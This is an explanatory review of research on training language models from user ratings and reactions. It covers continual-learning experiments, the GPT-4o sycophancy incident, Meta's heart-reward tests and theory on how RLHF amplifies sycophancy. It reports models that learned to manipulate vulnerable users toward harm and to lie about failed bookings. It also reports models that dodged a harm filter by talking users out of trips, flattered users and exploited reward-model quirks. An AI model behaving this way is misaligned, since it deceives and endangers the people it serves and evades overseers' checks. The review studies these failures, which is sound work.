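*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a language model keeps learning from its users for weeks or months. A small Qwen3 model did 30 tasks a day for a simulated user who reacted in words. Each night a judge chose the attempts that seemed to have gone well, and the software trained the model to imitate them. Kongsilp ran the experiment 127 times, mainly to compare judges. Most runs lasted 14 days, and the longest lasted a year.

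In most runs, a model with 0.6 billion parameters shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store. Its score, from 0 to 100, measured how well its purchases matched 50 requests it never trained on. Before training, it bought something for only 19% of the requests and usually ran out of steps on the others. With accurate lessons, it bought something for 99%, but the products matched the requests no better than before. Training therefore mostly changed the model's ability to finish a purchase.

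Some judges used the true result or the model's assessment of its own work. Others, called "readers," were separate small models given the user's request and reaction but not the result. Kongsilp built three. The early reader was trained on one dataset of user satisfaction. The one-question reader was trained on a larger model's labels and rated only how satisfied the user was. The two-question reader first classified whether the user had given a clear verdict. None of the readers changed during a run.

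| Who chose the lessons | Simulated users | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no training) | Plain-spoken | 14.2 |
| The store's true score | Plain-spoken | 63.2 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | Plain-spoken | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Plain-spoken | 27.0 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | Plain-spoken | 23.1 |
| Early reader | Plain-spoken | 39.7 |
| One-question reader | Realistic | 22.5 |
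| Two-question reader | Realistic | 45.1 |

Models that judged their own work improved for about a week and then declined. In five year-long runs, models that also heard the user peaked at an average of 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5. One run that used the true score to judge the work ended at 61. Changing the design of the trained parameters didn't prevent the decline.

The plain-spoken users said one fixed kind of sentence for each outcome, or nothing. The realistic users had personalities, and about half of those who got no product gave up, often thanking the model warmly. In one case, the model bought nothing for a shopper who wanted loafers, and the shopper thanked it for trying and left. The one-question reader gave this reaction full marks, so the model learned from the failed attempt as if it had succeeded.

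Lessons like this made scores fall to between 0 and 3 on the first day in three of the five runs with the one-question reader, and those runs never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57. With the two-question reader, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 that the true score produced. The fifth collapsed after the model learned from a single polite give-up on the first night.

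### Why a few bad lessons did so much damage

The one-question reader mistook 15.8% of recorded give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 1.0% for the two-question reader. But the two-question reader also recognized fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70%. If acceptances represent good attempts and the other reactions represent bad ones, J was only slightly higher for the two-question reader, at 0.58 compared with 0.54. The one-question reader was already informative, so according to Rad and colleagues' theory, its mistakes should have slowed learning but not reversed it.

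That theory assumes many samples, but these runs had very few. A run with a reader accepted at most six attempts on its first night, so one failure could make up most of the training. Once the model had learned to leave the store empty-handed, almost all its attempts failed, and some of those failures earned more thanks. In the three collapsed runs, failed attempts made up at least 96% of all lessons.

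Later results depended largely on the first night. In seven of the 20 shopping runs with readers, the model learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those runs ended at 3 or below. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and no lesson was ever accepted in that run.

Across 97 WebShop runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to score lower on day 14 (rank correlation −0.81). Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can only supply failures. The correlation also comes mostly from differences between judges and is weak among the runs in which models judged themselves. The first-night comparison is better evidence that bad lessons caused the collapses, since all the runs started at about the same level.

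Keeping failures out of the lessons wasn't enough over longer periods. The four good runs with the two-question reader fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. The model was learning from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the true score was used to judge them.

Kongsilp doubts that scarcity alone explains the fade, because runs with the early reader had even fewer lessons and kept their gains. But those runs stopped at day 14, when the later ones were also still doing well. Part of the explanation may be that the model trained too often on the same few examples. The software kept retraining it on roughly the last 45 lessons, which took about three weeks to collect at two a day but only about two days at 20 a day. Kongsilp suggests limiting the true-score judge to two lessons a day to test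 whether scarce lessons are enough to cause the fade.

### Users who can't see the result

WebShop's simulated users always knew what the model had bought. Kongsilp then tested users who didn't know the result, using τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the model changes bookings, orders and phone plans in a database the customer can't see. This time the two-question reader correctly interpreted the customers' thanks as sincere, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures.

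A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on these lessons for 30 days in three runs. Its average success rate fell from 23% to 4% over all test tasks, and from 25% to 2% on airline tasks. With correct lessons, the airline rate rose from 28% to 35%, but the overall rate still fell from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of the correct lessons concerned airlines, so the training may have narrowed the model's skills. A smaller model declined less with the reader's lessons than with correct ones, probably because the reader gave it few lessons.

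Before training, the reader's approval was useful for retail tasks and misleading for airline tasks. The reader approved 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones, for a J of 0.44. For airline tasks, it approved 6% of successes and 30% of failures, for a J of −0.24. Some airline tasks require refusing the customer's request. Customers are unlikely to be grateful for a refusal, which could explain why the reader approved failures more often than successes.

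Politeness and ignorance therefore cause different errors. A polite shopper knows that the purchase failed but hides their disappointment, so a better reader can detect it. An airline customer who can't see the database has no hidden opinion, so even a perfect reader would conclude that they were satisfied. Solving that problem requires another source of information, such as a confirmation the customer can check or a later complaint or cancellation. Kongsilp proposes learning from such actions, because a shopper who politely gives up still doesn't buy anything.

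The large model that labeled the training examples also wrote some of the difficult reactions, but it still mistook about half of its own politely unhappy and sarcastic ones for approval. The two-question reader's success in WebShop was also not an independent test, because Kongsilp designed the shoppers and, after seeing the earlier failure, added to the labeling guide an example almost identical to the loafer reaction.

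These runs used very small models and simulated users, and they mainly tested imitation of accepted attempts, not full reinforcement learning. In WebShop, under every judge except the true score, the model also got a second try at rejected tasks and was trained to prefer a successful retry over the failed attempt. This extra training may explain part of the gap between judges.

### Learning which users to manipulate

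Users may approve of a harmful answer even when they see and understand it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The training used KTO, a method that makes liked answers more likely and disliked ones less likely. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost all the conversations.

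| Conversation | What tended to earn approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success or discourage the trip |
| Advice about a first harmful act, such as smoking | Conversations in which the user went ahead and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
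| Politics | Agreement with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

Unlike the booking users and the airline customers, who couldn't see the failure, the therapy users could see exactly what they were approving. Reading more carefully or knowing more about the outcome wouldn't have changed the reward they gave, so changing it required a different grader.

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy chats, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users reward harmful encouragement and gave the others sensible preferences. Background details suggested which users were dependent or easily persuaded. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. Khursheed and colleagues' model later learned, similarly, to treat users who claimed to be its graders differently from everyone else.

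The model can learn a separate response for each group, so the sensible majority doesn't protect the vulnerable users. Suppose J is 0.9 for 98% of users and −0.9 for the remaining 2%. The average is 0.86, which suggests an excellent grader, but training pushes the model toward bad answers whenever it recognizes someone from the small group.

Standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often failed to detect the change, with scores hardly moving even when every user had rewarded bad behavior. When only 2% of users had done so, the therapy model's scores no longer differed from the original model's. When a trained model was allowed to reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

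Adding ordinary safety examples improved the benchmark scores but otherwise made little difference, even when they formed 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of their trips, which the judging model was less likely to catch.

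The harmful behavior also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and a form of imitation training gave similar results in preliminary experiments. But language models played the users, and Williams and colleagues call the setup for harmful advice unrealistic. They argue that the findings would apply even if only a small minority of real people gave feedback like the simulated users'. They also cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

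## Ratings and training in deployed assistants

Most people who use an assistant never rate its answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. The developers clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down about 200 times in about 36,000 turns of conversation, a rate of 0.6%. Heart reactions are rarer still, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found them on about 0.1% of the messages that Meta's AI chatbot sent.

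Users who rate their conversations with an AI assistant mostly rate them positively. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 563,612 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated, and 79.8% had a thumbs-up. The share rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025.

Written reactions are often much more critical. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 exchanges from the WildChat collection and found that 17% of users' next messages were negative about the previous answer and 1% were positive. *WildFeedback* (2024) found dissatisfaction in 13,582 of 148,715 WildChat conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. In the Google data, about 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive. Users can leave once their problem is solved, but they have to write again to get a wrong answer fixed.

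ChatGPT seems to be an exception. According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), which reports follow-ups classified automatically, positive ones outnumbered negative ones by more than four to one by mid-2025. The ratio was about seven to one in conversations about self-expression and two to one for technical help. These figures depend on how the classifier defines a positive follow-up, so they can't show that ChatGPT's users were happier than WildChat's.

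How close approval comes to its maximum also depends on how developers treat unrated answers. Suppose users rate 0.6% of answers and give 80% of those a thumbs-up. If the developer discards the unrated answers, the approval rate is 80%. Counting them as approvals raises it to 99.9%, and counting them as disapprovals lowers it to 0.5%.

### Who rates, and when

Users often leave answers unrated for reasons unrelated to the answers themselves. In the survey behind *Constraining Participation* (2024), 34.6% of the people who didn't rate ChatGPT's answers were unaware that they could, and 26.9% lacked the time or interest. Those who do rate may be reacting to unusually good or bad conversations. Users of Meta's chatbot often give a heart to end a conversation warmly. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that some users praised a model to encourage it to perform harmful tasks.

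Online marketplaces have a longer history of scores clustering near the top. When a low score can cost a driver or a host income, many customers give five stars to anything acceptable and use four stars to complain. Buyers then have to choose between sellers with 4.7 and 4.9 stars, and a few unusual ratings can decide which seller ranks higher. If a seller has 20 ratings averaging 4.9, one careless three-star review lowers the average to 4.81, while twelve more five-star reviews instead would raise it only to 4.94. Chatbot users have less reason to be generous, because a chatbot has no income to lose. But when the only choices are thumbs up and thumbs down, a merely acceptable answer may well get a thumbs up.

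Claude's approval may have risen because of this kind of inflation, better answers, or a change in who gives ratings. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models fail less often at basic tasks, complaints about such failures should make up less of the feedback. Software development made up a shrinking share of the rated conversations.

### Approval of potentially harmful conversations

Which answers get approval matters more for training than the overall approval rate. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 look for three kinds of risk in more than 500,000 of the rated conversations. In the first, the assistant may distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming that relatives are conspiring against them. In the second, the user lets the assistant make moral judgments, such as whether a partner is a bad person. In the third, the user hands over personal decisions and may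 send messages the assistant wrote word for word.

For each of the three risks, conversations that the classifier rated moderate or severe got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation, and this held across subject areas. If avoiding these risks counts as good, the thumbs ratings had a J below zero for that property.

A smaller group of conversations contained signs that the harm had actually happened. When users had adopted a false belief, their ratings were still above average. When they had acted against their own values or accepted a judgment that didn't reflect them, ratings were well below average, probably because the signs of such harm often included regret. Users seem to rate this kind of help lower once they notice the harm, but those who believe a false claim have no reason to think they were harmed.

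The comparison can't show that users approved because of the risky content. They rated whole conversations, and a long, warm exchange may please them for other reasons. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer at the same point. The classifier also adds some uncertainty. In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings fell within one severity level of a human's, but mild and moderate cases are only one level apart.

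Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts chosen to invite risky responses. They then used the reward model to pick the best answer from progressively larger samples.

The share of wins that went to risky answers stayed about the same as the number of samples grew. It would have risen if the reward model favored those answers and fallen if it disfavored them. Training on this reward model would therefore do little to make Claude more or less careful on such prompts, and its existing tendency would probably remain.

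### What lopsided ratings teach a reward model

A deployed assistant usually shows a user one answer to a prompt, so GRPO can't use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to compare a group of answers. Developers instead train a reward model on ratings from many separate conversations and use it to score new answers.

When most ratings are the same, a reward model can predict them fairly well without using the content of the answer. If 80% of ratings are positive, it can predict an 80% chance of approval every time. Only 0.1% of answers get a heart, so always predicting "no heart" is right 99.9% of the time. To do better, the model has to learn what distinguishes the answers that get the rarer rating.

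In the usual training method, each rating pushes the score of the rated answer in proportion to

$$y - \hat{p}$$

where y is 1 for approval and 0 otherwise, and p̂ is the predicted chance of approval. Once the reward model predicts the average of 0.8, each thumbs-up pushes by +0.2 and each thumbs-down by −0.8. The pushes cancel for any feature that is equally common in approved and rejected answers. They don't cancel for a feature that is more common in one group, whether that feature is a factual error, a refusal or a farewell.

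Training with a reward model can change the policy even when users approve of nearly every answer. If a user would approve every answer in a group, the reward model will usually still give those answers slightly different scores, and GRPO magnifies the differences.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe such problems in Meta's training of social chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained reward models to predict users' reactions, including thumbs ratings, and found four biases. The last column of the table follows from GRPO's baseline, which cancels any amount added equally to every score in a group.

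| Pattern in the ratings | What the reward model can learn | Does GRPO's baseline remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Users skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer | To prefer long answers over questions | No |
| Thumbs-ups cluster at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes | To prefer flattery and farewells | No |
| The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation | To recognize the task | Mostly |
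| Users' moods carry over from earlier turns | To score the earlier conversation | Mostly |

The last two biases still prevent the reward model from learning much of what it could about quality. They can also distort any step that compares scores across prompts. When Nie and colleagues selected training prompts with low average scores, role-play and romantic prompts appeared four times as often as they should have, because longer conversations systematically scored lower. Selecting the prompts whose scores varied most was a better way to find difficult ones.

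In the round of training that produced the twelfth version, the reward model's ratings diverged sharply from users' behavior. On user traffic, the reward model rated the new version's answers higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal traffic, the figure was only 43.7%. In a seven-day live test, the new version barely changed how regularly people used the characters (+0.05%) and reduced active users' engagement with them by 2.9%. Its answers also contained many more emojis.

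Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, meaning the model had exploited quirks of the reward model that didn't reflect what users wanted. Thumbs ratings can't be the only cause, because the main reward came from trained annotators who compared answers. Afterwards, the team aimed to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%. It also no longer considered predictions of users' reactions suitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, and used them only to help choose answers for the model to imitate.

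Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 23, 2024 agreed with annotators on 60.8% of live-chat comparisons in its latest batch, but on only 50.3% in the October batch, which is about chance. Adding the October data to its training data raised agreement on that batch to 64.4%. A reward model can therefore lose nearly all its ability to predict which answers people prefer as the assistant and its conversations change.

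Not every bad habit came from the reward. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps. They concluded that the model had learned the habit from earlier turns in the training conversations.

### Training on "Love" reactions

Meta tested the effect of rewarding users' approval more directly in its general-purpose chatbot. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether people would return. A rate of hearts ten percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of returning in the second week. The same rise in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds, and a similar rise in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds.

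Han and colleagues trained a reward model on 1 million examples. A random sample of that size would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so they raised the share of answers with hearts to 10%. In principle, resampling raises every predicted chance of a heart without changing which answers rank highest. It gives the reward model more hearts to learn from but doesn't correct any bias in who gives them or when. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, even if the user had liked it.

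The reward model was good at predicting hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often responses received hearts during live tests. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live test.

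| Weight on hearts | Answers with a heart | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.110% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.128% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one. The 28% increase amounted to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. The estimate for the lower weight is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. That interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats multiple prompts from the same person as independent.

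After training on hearts, the chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The most strongly trained version learned to end conversations for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

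The table's helpfulness scores come from another reward model, trained on expert annotators' judgments. Han and colleagues report declines of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the scale has no natural zero. Under the standard formula for comparisons, a difference of 0.25 points means an annotator would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time. This average loss is modest, but the loss could be larger on questions where facts matter.

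This experiment is strong evidence that rewarding approval changes an assistant's behavior, because users were randomly assigned to versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. It also shows why a rising approval rate can mislead a developer, since users gave more hearts to a model that would be less helpful by annotators' standards.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a similar problem on a much larger scale in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. On April 24 and 25, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the assistant noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

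Over the weekend, OpenAI saw that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late on Sunday, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a second post, on May 2, it said the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, better use of ChatGPT's memory of its users, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

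OpenAI's tests missed the problem mainly because none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and because users in small live tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the live tests and the generally good evaluation results, a decision it later called wrong. A live test that measures approval is a poor check on a model trained to win approval, because the test and the training signal can be wrong in the same way.

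OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behavior problems block a launch, even when live tests looked good. It also said it would give long-term user satisfaction much more weight when using feedback, and that some future releases might go first to volunteer testers.

### Whether the ratings were uninformative

It would be easy to conclude that the thumbs had simply become meaningless. But meaningless ratings would make a model drift in no particular direction, while GPT-4o moved toward agreement. An invented example with two rewards shows the difference. Suppose a flattering answer loses 0.3 points on the main reward and gains 0.2 points from users' ratings:

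| Weight on main reward | Weight on ratings | Effect of flattery on total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | −0.25 |
| 50% | 50% | −0.05 |
| 30% | 70% | +0.05 |

Flattery increases the total reward once the ratings have more than 60% of the weight. If flattery didn't affect the ratings, adding them would weaken the penalty for it but never turn it into a gain, unless something else favored flattery. OpenAI hasn't published the weights and suspects other parts of the update as well, so the example doesn't prove that the thumbs ratings caused the change. It does show why noise in the ratings is an unlikely explanation.

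There is also good evidence that users' reactions contain information about quality. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on 186,000 examples from WildChat, using another model to interpret users' follow-up messages. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore superficial style, their 8-billion-parameter model chose the better answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On another benchmark, RewardBench, their model scored 86.0%, below most of the conventional models.

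A small share of misleading reactions could still do great damage. Users often complain when a model properly refuses a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the data. Without this correction, their smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring proper refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. But its accuracy at preferring helpful answers when requests were ordinary rose from 72.0% to 97.0%, so the correction also made the reward model favor refusals too often.

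Written feedback can also reveal problems that a model would miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model fixed the problem with its answer in 54.7% of difficult cases with the user's feedback and 48.5% without it. A thumb rating contains much less information than a written complaint, but OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually points to a real problem.

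The ratings used for GPT-4o therefore probably reflected both quality and agreeableness. Agreeableness matters more as models improve. If nearly all answers are competent, they differ less in quality, so agreeableness can account for more of the remaining difference in approval. Similarly, when one reward reaches its ceiling, other rewards have more influence.

### How training amplifies a small preference for agreement

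Even a slight preference for agreeable answers can have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze what happens when a user's prompt contains a false belief and the model can either agree or correct it. Their theorem has the same form as Cho and colleagues' result on safety: ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of an answer with reward r by e^(hr), apart from a common rescaling, where h is the strength of the optimization. (A weaker KL penalty means a larger h.) If the model initially agrees with probability p, training changes that probability by

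$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Here m₁ is the average of e^(hr) over agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over corrections. Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. When optimization is weak, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections.

Suppose people prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, only slightly more often than chance. A standard reward model would learn to score it ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, higher. If the model initially agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and all answers of each kind earn the same reward, the formula gives:

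| Optimization strength h | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

Choosing the highest-scoring answer from several samples has a similar effect. Under the same assumptions, the highest-scoring of eight answers agrees whenever at least one of the eight does, which happens 83% of the time. The size of the reward gap doesn't matter, because only the ranking determines which answer is chosen.

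A majority of raters can favor agreement without causing this. If nine out of ten corrections each win 45% of comparisons against the agreeing answer and the tenth wins 90%, agreeing answers win just over half of all comparisons. The corrections still have the higher average reward, because the tenth scores so well. Shapira and colleagues prove that under weak optimization the outcome depends on the average log-odds of preferring agreement, which gives extra weight to strong preferences like the one for the tenth correction.

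To measure how often reward models favor agreement, researchers added a false belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the false belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of samples increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

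The reward models therefore favored correction on most prompts, but their effect depended on the question. This makes the result from Anthropic's reward model less reassuring, because an unchanged overall rate of risky answers could mean that the reward model is neutral on every prompt, or that it encourages such answers on some prompts and discourages them on others.

The theorems assume unlimited rating data, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and training that reaches the ideal policy, so the percentages in the example above are illustrations rather than forecasts. The comparison of average rewards can also fail under strong optimization, when a few answers with extreme scores dominate. If the starting model almost never agrees with a false belief, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so moderate optimization has little to amplify.

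Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement at its original level, which is about 0.2 points in the example. They haven't tested this exact correction in training. It also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model might learn to imply agreement in ways the detector misses.

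They also conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer, because someone who holds a false belief is more likely to reward a model for agreeing with it. In deployed assistants, nearly every thumbs-up comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture by comparing users' ratings with those of independent raters on the same answers.

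### Comparisons that companies haven't published

Few such direct comparisons are public. To find out what caused GPT-4o's sycophancy, OpenAI could retrain the update without the thumbs reward, then without each of the other changes, and compare the results. It may have done this privately, but it reported no such results in its two posts. Nie and colleagues describe the four biases but don't say how strong each one was, and they didn't isolate the effect of thumbs in the failed twelfth version.

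Ratings collected over time can't replace these experiments. In months when mental-health conversations made up a larger share of Claude's feedback data, risky conversations were also more common within that category, with a correlation of 0.92. For software development, the correlation was −0.92. The data cover only about 14 months, and any two quantities that rise steadily over such a period will be strongly correlated, so the mental-health result is weak evidence that risky answers attract people who seek emotional support. Sharma and colleagues caution that changes in who used or rated Claude could also explain the pattern.

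A more informative study would randomly give users either a validating answer or a more careful one at the same point in a conversation, then ask for a rating immediately and again a few weeks later. Comparing the two ratings would show whether users come to regret what they approved, and would test OpenAI's hope that long-term satisfaction is a better guide than immediate approval. The study would also need to check whether the answers were accurate, because a user who still believes a comforting falsehood may be just as satisfied a month later.

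None of these companies has described training on ratings that had become almost entirely positive. Claude's 80% approval rate is well short of that. At that rate, eight independent ratings would all be positive only about 17% of the time, so ratings still distinguish between many conversations. The evidence from deployed assistants therefore mostly concerns approval that depends on the wrong things, and it can't show how an assistant would change if users approved everything.
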